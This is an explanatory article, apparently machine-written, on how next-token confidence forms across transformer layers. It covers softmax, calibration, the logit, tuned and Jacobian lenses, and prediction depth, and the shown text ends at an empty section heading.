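# How next-token confidence forms across the layers of transformer language models

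## How a language model's internal state becomes a next-token probability

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To generate an answer, a program repeatedly picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compute each prediction in a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors it receives from the layer below.

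A transformer computes next-token probabilities only after its final layer. But anyone who has the model's weights can also inspect the vectors at earlier layers, and since 2020 researchers have decoded these vectors into provisional predictions with methods such as the logit lens. These predictions provide evidence about when a token first becomes the most likely, whether later layers replace it, and what determines its final probability. Engineers have also tried to use them to stop computation early, make answers more factual, and detect wrong ones.

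### The path of one token through the layers

*Week 1*, a Northeastern University tutorial on the internal workings of language models, uses the example text "Miles Davis plays the", for which a good next token is "trumpet". The model holds one vector for each token position and predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which here is the position of "the".

That vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a learned table. At this stage, the vector for "the" contains nothing about Miles Davis. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has vectors of 768 numbers. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a more recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists vectors of 7,168 numbers and 93 layers.

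Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the present and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result at the present position. This is how something about "Miles Davis" can reach the position of "the". The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write it as

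MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The MLP multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second learned matrix to restore the original length. The b terms are learned constants. A transformer's neurons are the entries of the intermediate vector, between the two matrices.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. If h(l) is the hidden state that layer l receives and F is everything the layer computes, then

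h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

The notation hides one thing: through attention, F also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions.

Modern models use pre-normalization, in which each part of a layer works on a normalized copy of the summed vector. The normalization leaves the stream unchanged. The older arrangement normalizes the stream itself, between layers. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) compares the two and notes that pre-normalization needs one more normalization, right before the prediction.

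The usual form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the overall size of the vector disappears and only the proportions survive. (A late layer can exploit this to shrink all the scores at once, by adding length in a direction that has almost no effect on any token's score.)

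The unembedding comes last. It is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalized vector and a token's row is that token's logit, or raw score. GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits in this step.

### From scores to probabilities

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "trumpet", 2 for "horn" and 1 for "piano":

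| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 |
| horn | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| piano | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

The middle column adds up to 64.71, so the probability of "trumpet" is 54.60 / 64.71, or 0.84. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three would change nothing. Halving the three logits would halve those differences, and "trumpet" would still lead, but with a probability of 0.63.

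Confidence, in the plainest sense, is the probability of the top token, here 0.84. It ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed. A model that splits its prediction evenly between two tokens has a confidence of 0.5, and so does a model that gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to each of fifty others, though the second prediction is much more diffuse. Entropy captures the difference:

H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

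The even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and the diffuse prediction has 3.8 bits. The trumpet distribution has 0.76 bits, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.58. High entropy means low confidence, and Stolfo and colleagues use entropy to measure confidence.

To compare two distributions, for instance a provisional prediction q and the final one p, researchers mostly use KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

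The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that p favors. Swapping p and q generally changes the result. If p is the trumpet distribution and q gives each token one third, the divergence is 0.83 bits. If q instead comes from the halved logits, the divergence is 0.17 bits. The top token is the same in both distributions, so a layer can change the distribution without changing which token is most likely.

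Training uses the same probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss would be 0.25 bits if that token were "trumpet" and 4.6 bits if it were "piano". A confident mistake produces a large loss, so training shapes the size of the probabilities as well as their ranking.

### When confidence matches accuracy

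A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so a single wrong prediction at 0.8 is not evidence of bad calibration.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the common summary of calibration. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) gives the standard method, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

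ECE = Σ (size of bin / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.9 and 70 answers are correct. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.6 and 60 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.20.

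The ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model can also have an ECE of zero by guessing at random on four-option questions with a confidence of 0.25 each time, so calibration error means little without the model's accuracy.

### Confidence in a token, in an answer, and in words

A next-token probability is a forecast of which token comes next in a text. In a multiple-choice test where the whole answer is one letter, the probability of "B" also serves as the confidence that B is right. Base models, which are pre-trained on text but not instruction-tuned, are often well calibrated on such questions.

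When answers are free-form, a model's confidence in its next token can differ from its confidence in its answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of France's capital, which a model could answer with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose the probabilities for the first token are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.3 for "It's" and 0.2 for "The", and every continuation names Paris. The model's confidence in the answer is then 1, even though its confidence in the first token is only 0.5, because the uncertainty is all about phrasing.

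Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by sampling many responses to each question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share of responses in the largest group. By this measure, base models that replied with a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably so, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step first. The proposed explanation is part theorem and part conjecture. If a model is 70% confident in the meaning of its answers but right 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every phrasing of its favored answer. Pre-training should make such an easy improvement, as long as the model can work out what its answer will probably be before it starts writing.

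A model can also state its confidence when asked. The simplest account, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls first-order, is that the stated number simply reports the token probabilities behind the answer. The evidence fits this poorly. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 on classification tasks and compared the ratings with the probability of the chosen option. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. It was higher, at 0.48, for averages over whole tasks and models, but those averages don't help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

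Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how well token probabilities and stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four models that answered without a reasoning phase, token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated confidence between 0.51 and 0.68. Stated confidence was generally better at predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain. A finding about one measure of confidence therefore needs to be tested before it is applied to another. Lens readings concern the probability of a single token.

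### Layers as successive revisions of one prediction

Apply the update equation from the embedding h(0) upward through all L layers, and the last hidden state is a sum:

h(L) = h(0) + F(h(0)) + F(h(1)) + … + F(h(L−1))

where each F belongs to its own layer. Every hidden state along the way has the same number of entries as the last one and differs from it only by what the remaining layers add. One can therefore treat it as a draft, put it through the final normalization and unembedding, and get a distribution over the vocabulary. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, accordingly describe each layer as an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token.

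Before any layer has run, the model's prediction of the next token is poor. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. At best, such a model can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". After "the", it could predict only the tokens that commonly follow "the".

The algebra permits this view but does not establish it, since any vector of the right length will yield some distribution. What would support it is a reason for each layer to improve the draft. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found one for image classifiers with the same update equation. Write loss(h) for the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to h. If each update is small, then approximately

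loss(h(L)) ≈ loss(h(i)) + Σ F(h(j)) · g(j)

where the sum runs over the layers from i upward and g(j) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest at h(j). Training pushes the left side down. One way to achieve that is to make the products on the right negative, which means that each layer takes a step downhill.

Their measurements mostly fit this account. Updates pointed against the gradient throughout, most clearly in the upper layers, and late layers corrected many images that were already close to flipping between right and wrong. But in two of the four networks, the first few layers changed the vector by up to twice its own length, so the small-step argument fails there. The loss on test images also rose after the last layer, so a revision does not always improve the prediction.

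Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity between the two, which would be −1 for a step straight downhill, never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would produce, since 95% of random pairs of vectors with eight million entries had a similarity above −0.0006. But it is still small, because a cosine of 0.05 means that only a quarter of one percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The result supports a steady drift toward better predictions, but most of each update could serve other purposes, such as storing information for later layers. Separate work by Elhage and colleagues makes this likely, because embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a small fraction of the residual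 stream's dimensions, leaving the rest free for communication between layers.

Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. One motive is that under pre-normalization the hidden state grows with depth, so that any one layer's share of it shrinks, a problem that *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports under the Kimi team's name for it, dilution. Kimi K3 lets layers draw on earlier layers' outputs with learned attention weights, at a cost that Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts at about 4% more training and 2% more inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream of several parallel vectors, X, with the update

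X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

Here A blends the parallel vectors into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes them together. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a small model with four streams, zeroed two at a time and then restored one. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 84% of the damage to the output distribution on average, and restoring the second undid 59%, so reading only one stream could miss a lot of information.

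Even with a single plain stream, different histories across the layers can produce exactly the same final vector. "Trumpet" might take the lead halfway up the stack with a probability of 0.3, and the upper layers might simply raise it to 0.84. Or "horn" might lead until the second-to-last layer. We therefore can't tell from the output alone at which layers the chosen token takes the lead, or at which layers it gains its probability.

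## Reading predictions from intermediate layers with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to see which token ranks highest at an earlier layer. It treats the hidden state after any layer as if it came from the last layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*.

### The logit lens

If W_U is the unembedding, the model's logits, seen from layer l, are

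logits = W_U Norm(h(l) + F(h(l)) + … + F(h(L−1)))

The logit lens leaves out the additions:

LogitLens(h(l)) = W_U Norm(h(l))

After the softmax, a logit lens reading is exactly what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. No layers remain after the last one, so the reading there equals the model's real prediction. Later layers do add to the result at earlier points, so only experiments can show how informative those readings are.

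Nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The readings converge on the model's output, even when that output is wrong. After "model with 175", they moved from "million" to a comma, although the abstract has "billion".

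In most cases, the lens's predictions had narrowed to far fewer candidates by the middle layers, even if their order was still wrong, and the KL divergence from the final output fell fairly smoothly after the first layer. One exception was a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" at the second occurrence, but the word ranked low until the very last layers, even though the model only had to copy it from the first.

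After the first layer, the reading was already closer to the output than to the input, although nostalgebraist had expected early readings to resemble the input token and only late ones the output. An addendum to the post qualifies this finding. The KL divergence jumped much less when measured from the input's side, and many input tokens kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high for so large a vocabulary.

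The logit lens wouldn't work on every possible model. A model could have the same outputs as GPT-2 even if every layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the lens would produce gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. First, each layer adds to the vector, so old content stays where it was unless a layer moves it. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors many small changes over a few large ones. Both are only tendencies, and some models follow them less than GPT-2 does.

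### Where the logit lens fails

Using the logit lens, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The method also worked poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other openly released models. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token itself, which reflects what the vector contains rather than a prediction of the next token. Nostalgebraist had already noticed the problem with GPT-Neo in 2021 and tried running the model's last layer on the intermediate hidden state before unembedding it, which helped only partly.

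Readings that look sensible can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. If the lens is unbiased, the two averages should match for every token, even if the lens is wrong at individual positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Roughly, the lens gave a typical token between 1/16 and 1/32 of the average probability that the final output gave it. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which were trained separately, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

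Bias of this size makes a prediction trajectory hard to interpret. If the probability of "trumpet" rises from layer 10 to the last layer, the later layers may have extracted evidence for "trumpet" from the text, or the lens may underestimate that token's probability at layer 10 on every text.

The logit lens sets the contribution of the remaining layers to zero. This is one source of bias, because those layers may add something similar on all inputs, and the final prediction may depend on it.

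A second problem is representational drift, in which different layers store the same information in different directions. Belrose and colleagues measured it with covariance matrices, which record how each pair of entries in the hidden state varies together across texts. In Pythia 12B, the farther apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply even from those of nearby layers, and the unembedding is trained to read the final layer's format.

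Hidden states also tend to have a few outlier dimensions, entries that vary far more than all the others. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance. Outlier dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers, and this can distort the lens's predictions because the final normalization divides by the spread of the whole vector. If an intermediate state has a huge entry that the last hidden state would lack, the normalization can shrink all the other entries.

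*LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) extended the logit lens to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, with separate readings for the attention and MLP parts of a layer. This makes the method easier to run on newer models, but it doesn't correct the lens's bias.

### Building the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two steps. The first adds a learned constant vector b(l) to the hidden state, in place of the zero that the logit lens assumes:

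LogitLens(h(l) + b(l))

Ignoring normalization, suppose that a middle layer gives logits of 4 for "trumpet", 2 for "horn" and 5 for "piano", and that the remaining layers lower the logit of "piano" by 4 on every text. The logit lens would rank "piano" first, with a probability of 0.71. A learned constant can subtract this 4 in advance, which changes the logits to 4, 2 and 1 and puts "trumpet" first, with a probability of 0.84.

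A constant can't help with drift. If the layer stores its evidence for "trumpet" in a direction that the unembedding associates with "horn", something has to turn the vector first. The second step therefore adds a learned matrix A(l):

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The matrix and the constant together make an affine map, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator. Every layer has its own. Training starts from the identity matrix, so that the tuned lens begins close to the plain logit lens, and then adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimize the average of

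KL(p‖q(l))

where p is the model's final distribution and q(l) is the reading at layer l. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding, so it needs far fewer new parameters than training a new unembedding for each layer. In the smallest GPT-2, where hidden states have 768 numbers, A(l) has about 590,000 entries, while a new unembedding would have nearly 39 million. When Belrose and colleagues trained new unembeddings, they needed more steps and larger batches and often got worse predictions.

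The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all cases, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For GPT-Neo, the lens included the model's last layer. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss. The loss tended to be larger when the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation −0.78), which supports drift as part of the explanation. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, about as well on conversations as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

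The layer at which a model seems to start predicting a token can depend on the lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. On a prompt about the "best of times", the tuned lens showed an MLP unit promoting "worst" at layer 3, and the relevant computation became visible about six layers earlier than with the raw logit lens. "Worst" ranked first only in the final layers, 9 to 11. Prediction depth, the layer after which the top token stops changing, also depends on the lens.

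### Why the lens learns from the model's output

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output rather than the token that actually comes next. The hidden state still contains a lot of information about the input, and a lens trained on the true tokens could learn to use it to make predictions that the model never makes. Training on the model's output doesn't reward the lens for predicting the next token better than the model does. For example, GPT-2's final prediction after "175" is a comma, so the lens should also predict a comma there.

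*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used both kinds of target. It tested Google's Gemma 4 E4B on texts from a hidden Markov model, an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. At intermediate layers, the tuned lens with the usual target gave predictions closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. This lens was not trained on the true probabilities, so the paper attributes the better predictions to the model's hidden states. It also suggests, more tentatively, that later layers shift the output toward patterns learned in pre-training that don't suit the artificial process.

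The target does not stop a lens from anticipating what later layers will do. If the lens could be any function at all, the one with the lowest average KL divergence would be

q(h) = average of p over all cases in which the hidden state is h

The hidden state at one position does not determine the final output, because later attention layers bring in information from other positions. The best reading is therefore an average over the outputs that might follow. Suppose a hidden state leads to a final probability of 0.9 for "trumpet" half the time and 0.1 the other half. The ideal reading is 0.5, even though the model never outputs 0.5. An affine lens adds more uncertainty because it can miss information stored in a more complicated form. So low confidence in a middle layer may reflect how hard the rest of the computation is to predict, and not necessarily a balance between two candidates.

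When a lens can extract nothing useful from a layer, it best matches the final output by giving each token a probability close to its overall frequency. Something like this happens in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about the first third of the model, removing the tuned lens's constant made its readings nearly the same as the logit lens's. Because that constant is the same for every text, a tuned lens at an early layer can match the final output better than a logit lens without extracting any more information about the particular text.

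### Testing the lens by intervention

The tuned lens could match the model's output closely by relying on accidental correlations, so Belrose and colleagues checked whether the directions in the hidden state that affect the lens's predictions also affect the model's.

They measured the influence of a direction v on a function f, which could be the lens or the rest of the model, by erasing v and comparing the outputs:

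influence(v; f) = average of KL(f(h)‖f(h with v erased))

Here, erasing a direction means replacing the hidden state's component along it with that component's average over a dataset. Setting the component to zero would be riskier, because the model could malfunction without a component that is large and almost constant, even though it carries no information about the text.

Causal basis extraction then looks for the direction with the most influence on the lens, next for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Belrose and colleagues erased each direction from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers to measure its influence on the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No direction had a large influence on the lens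 but little on the model. One would expect such directions if the lens relied on accidental correlations that the model doesn't use. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, however, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

Influence measures how much erasing a direction changes a prediction, but not which tokens become more or less likely. Erasing a direction might make "trumpet" more likely in the reading and less likely in the output, and the two effects would count as equally large. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, therefore compares how the probabilities change. The stimulus is the change in the reading's log probabilities after an intervention, and the response is the change in the final output's log probabilities. The alignment is the cosine similarity between the two, with more weight on tokens to which the model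 assigns high probability. The intervention replaced the part of the hidden state along the lens's ten most influential directions with the same part from a different, randomly chosen text.

In Pythia 160M, the alignment rose toward the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Some of the rise is inevitable, because the lens and the model have less room to differ when fewer layers remain. Lower alignment in early layers still means that the causal support is weakest for early readings, which bear most on when a prediction forms. Both tests also start from directions the lens relies on, so neither can show how much the model uses directions the lens ignores.

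### What a reading licenses

Suppose a lens gives "trumpet" a probability of 0.6 at layer 20. With the logit lens, this means the model would have output 0.6 if the later layers had added nothing. With a tuned lens, it means that an affine map fitted to other texts estimates a final probability of about 0.6 from this hidden state. In the tuned lens case, the hidden state usually carries some evidence for "trumpet" that a simple map can extract, although in an early layer the map's constant term may account for much of the probability. Neither result shows that any later layer uses that evidence.

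A probe is a classifier trained on labeled hidden states to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. It can find information other than next-token predictions, but it has more freedom than a lens to learn the task itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a standard check in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the probe gets 90% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels, the difference is 20 points, and much of the 90% may come from the probe's own ability to learn the task. The tuned lens is also a kind of probe, restricted by its affine map, its fixed unembedding and its training target.

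To show that a model uses something, one has to change it and watch the output. One option is to remove the direction w that a probe has found:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing information lowers the model's performance, that information probably contributed to it, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If performance does not change, the model may still have used the information, because other directions or routes could also supply it.

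Another option is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that offers patching and the logit lens side by side on large open models. In one example, the logit lens is applied to the layer-20 hidden state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying this hidden state into the run for a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands was enough to change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens alone would have suggested "France", which was neither the next word after "Tower" nor the answer after patching.

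Lenses can also miss information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. A function vector is the average difference between hidden states from prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. Adding it to the hidden state can make a model carry out a task, such as giving antonyms, when the prompt has no examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector produced correct answers more than 10% of the time, although the logit lens, applied to the model without the vector, ranked the right token in its top ten no more than 10% of the time at any layer. In five of those 10 cases, a small neural network trained as a probe found the answer, so the information was present and the lens had missed it.

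The other five are harder to interpret. The lens readings came from runs without the vector, so the needed information may have been missing until the vector supplied it. For most tasks, a steered answer also counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while a lens reading counted only if it gave the answer's first token immediately. Nadaf repeated the comparison with a simplified tuned lens, which closed only one of 14 gaps. But that lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the hidden state separately. It could not rotate the hidden state, which is needed to correct for drift, so the full tuned lens might have done better.

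### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is less useful for following the steps of a computation because it tends to "skip ahead" to the output, as Gurnee and colleagues describe it. They used prompts that require the model to work out something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens gave fragments below 58%, then "Mars" and then "red" above that.

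Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses another matrix in place of the remaining layers:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

JacobianLens(h(l)) = W_U Norm(J(l) h(l))

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Each entry of J(l) measures how much a tiny change in one entry of the hidden state changes an entry of the last hidden state, averaged over a thousand prompts. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the reading as an expectation over the model's future readouts.

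The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens both use a linear map, but they derive it differently. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, illustrates the difference with the word "basketball". The tuned lens in effect performs a regression, which finds what the last layer tends to contain when an earlier layer contains "basketball", including whatever the layers in between usually compute from it. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation, so it stays closer to what the hidden state contains at the earlier layer.

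On all six sets of prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered the known intermediate concepts best and the tuned lens did worst. On tasks with several reasoning steps, erasing the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the output about twice as much. However, the tuned lens's next-token predictions were closest to the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens's were further away than the logit lens's through most of the model. The Jacobian lens is unsuitable for measuring next-token confidence because its readings mix the next token with words the model might produce much later.

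The evidence from other models is mixed. The review reports successful replications on Qwen 3.6 27B for translation and typing errors, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the experiments had errors. It also says the method is likely to produce many false positives. Readers can try the method on Qwen through Neuronpedia's interactive site, *jacobian lens*. A post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small, which fits Anthropic's results. It also did worse on the tokens one to five places further on, where it should have had an advantage. The test was small, and the logit lens suits GPT-2 models unusually well.

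The post also shows that much of what looked like an early prediction was a preference for common tokens. The last step of both lenses adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, regardless of the hidden state. In GPT-2, this amount tends to be larger for common tokens (its correlation with log frequency was 0.66). Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank for the model's next token at the first layer from 43 to 910.

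### Readings and beliefs

Nostalgebraist wrote that the logit lens shows what GPT "believes" after each step, with the word in quotation marks. Belrose and colleagues give a reason for the quotation marks. A rational agent cannot expect its belief to move in a known direction. Someone who knows that further thought will raise their estimate from 1% to 4% should already hold 4%. As a formula, for any token v,

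probability of v now = expected probability of v later

A biased lens gives systematically wrong token probabilities. If it consistently assigns too little probability to certain tokens at layer 10, a gambler who knew this could bet on those tokens at the lens's odds and profit in the long run without looking at the text.

The tuned lens comes much closer to satisfying the condition on average. But satisfying it on average doesn't show that a lens's output is a belief about the text, because a lens that ignored the hidden state and always gave each token its average final probability would be perfectly unbiased.

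A belief should also guide what its holder does next, so for a lens reading to count as a belief, later layers would have to use it. The interventions on Pythia give some support for this in late layers of small models, but they test directions in the hidden state rather than the distribution a lens computes. On the Mars prompt, the same hidden states gave "Mars" or "red" depending on the lens, and nothing in the model's architecture singles out one reading as the real one.

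## The layer at which a prediction appears and the layer at which it settles

Suppose a model with eight layers has to continue the text "The capital of France is", and a lens gives the following invented trajectory:

| Layer | Top token | Its probability | Rank of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.06 | 900 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | the | 0.08 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
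| 4 | London | 0.34 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Paris | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 6 | Paris | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 7 | Paris | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 8 | Paris | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |

"Paris" enters the top ten at layer 2 and first becomes the top token at layer 3, but "London" overtakes it at layer 4. "Paris" is the top token again from layer 5 on, and its probability passes 0.8 at layer 7. A claim that the model "predicts Paris at layer N" could therefore mean layer 2, 3, 5 or 7, depending on the criterion.

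### Measuring when a prediction settles

Prediction depth is the layer from which the top token no longer changes. If top(l) is the top token at layer l and L is the last layer, then

prediction depth = smallest l for which top(l) = top(l+1) = … = top(L)

In the example, it is 5. The measure comes from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), which studies image classifiers and argues that a network effectively makes its prediction on an easy image after only a few layers. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues call the same event saturation in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024).

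Prediction depth needs no probability threshold, and it applies to wrong predictions as well as right ones. But it can only be computed after the last layer has run, so a program that stops at an intermediate layer can't use it. "Paris" ranks first at both layer 3 and layer 5, and its rank at layer 3 doesn't show that "London" is about to overtake it. The measure also ignores margins, so a switch between two tokens with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 counts as much as a complete reversal.

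*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions instead, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. A token counts as settled at the first layer whose reading has a divergence of 0.5 or less from the final output. This rule is looser than prediction depth, although the paper describes it as strict. A reading could come close to the final distribution, move far away again in later layers and still count as settled at the first approach.

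A change in the input can delay the layer at which a prediction settles while barely affecting the layer at which it first appears. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens on questions about a set of documents and varied the position of the relevant one. When that document was in the middle of a long prompt, the right answer first became the top prediction at about the usual layer but took many more layers to settle. Accuracy was also lowest with the document in this position.

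Predictions often settle late in the network. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. The logit lens may exaggerate how late predictions settle, since it can miss predictions that a tuned lens finds in earlier layers. The low figure for Llama is also hard to interpret, because the model got stuck in a loop, using only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048, and repeated text is easy to predict.

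The entropy of Hu's readings first rose with depth, then fell sharply around the middle layers, before most top tokens had settled. Probability can therefore concentrate on a few candidates before the final top token ranks first and stays there. At layer 4 of the invented trajectory, for example, "London" and "Paris" already have a combined probability of 0.64.

After the top prediction settles, some of the remaining layers' work is ranking the runners-up. Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the definition of saturation to the second, third and lower places. In one example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" held first place from layer 44, "ball" held second from layer 45 and "ribbon" held third from layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, lower places tended to settle later. Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret this as a series of separate tasks, in which the model determines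 one place after another. However, a weaker form of the same order appeared in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, so at least some of it comes from the architecture rather than training.

### Frequent tokens in the first layers

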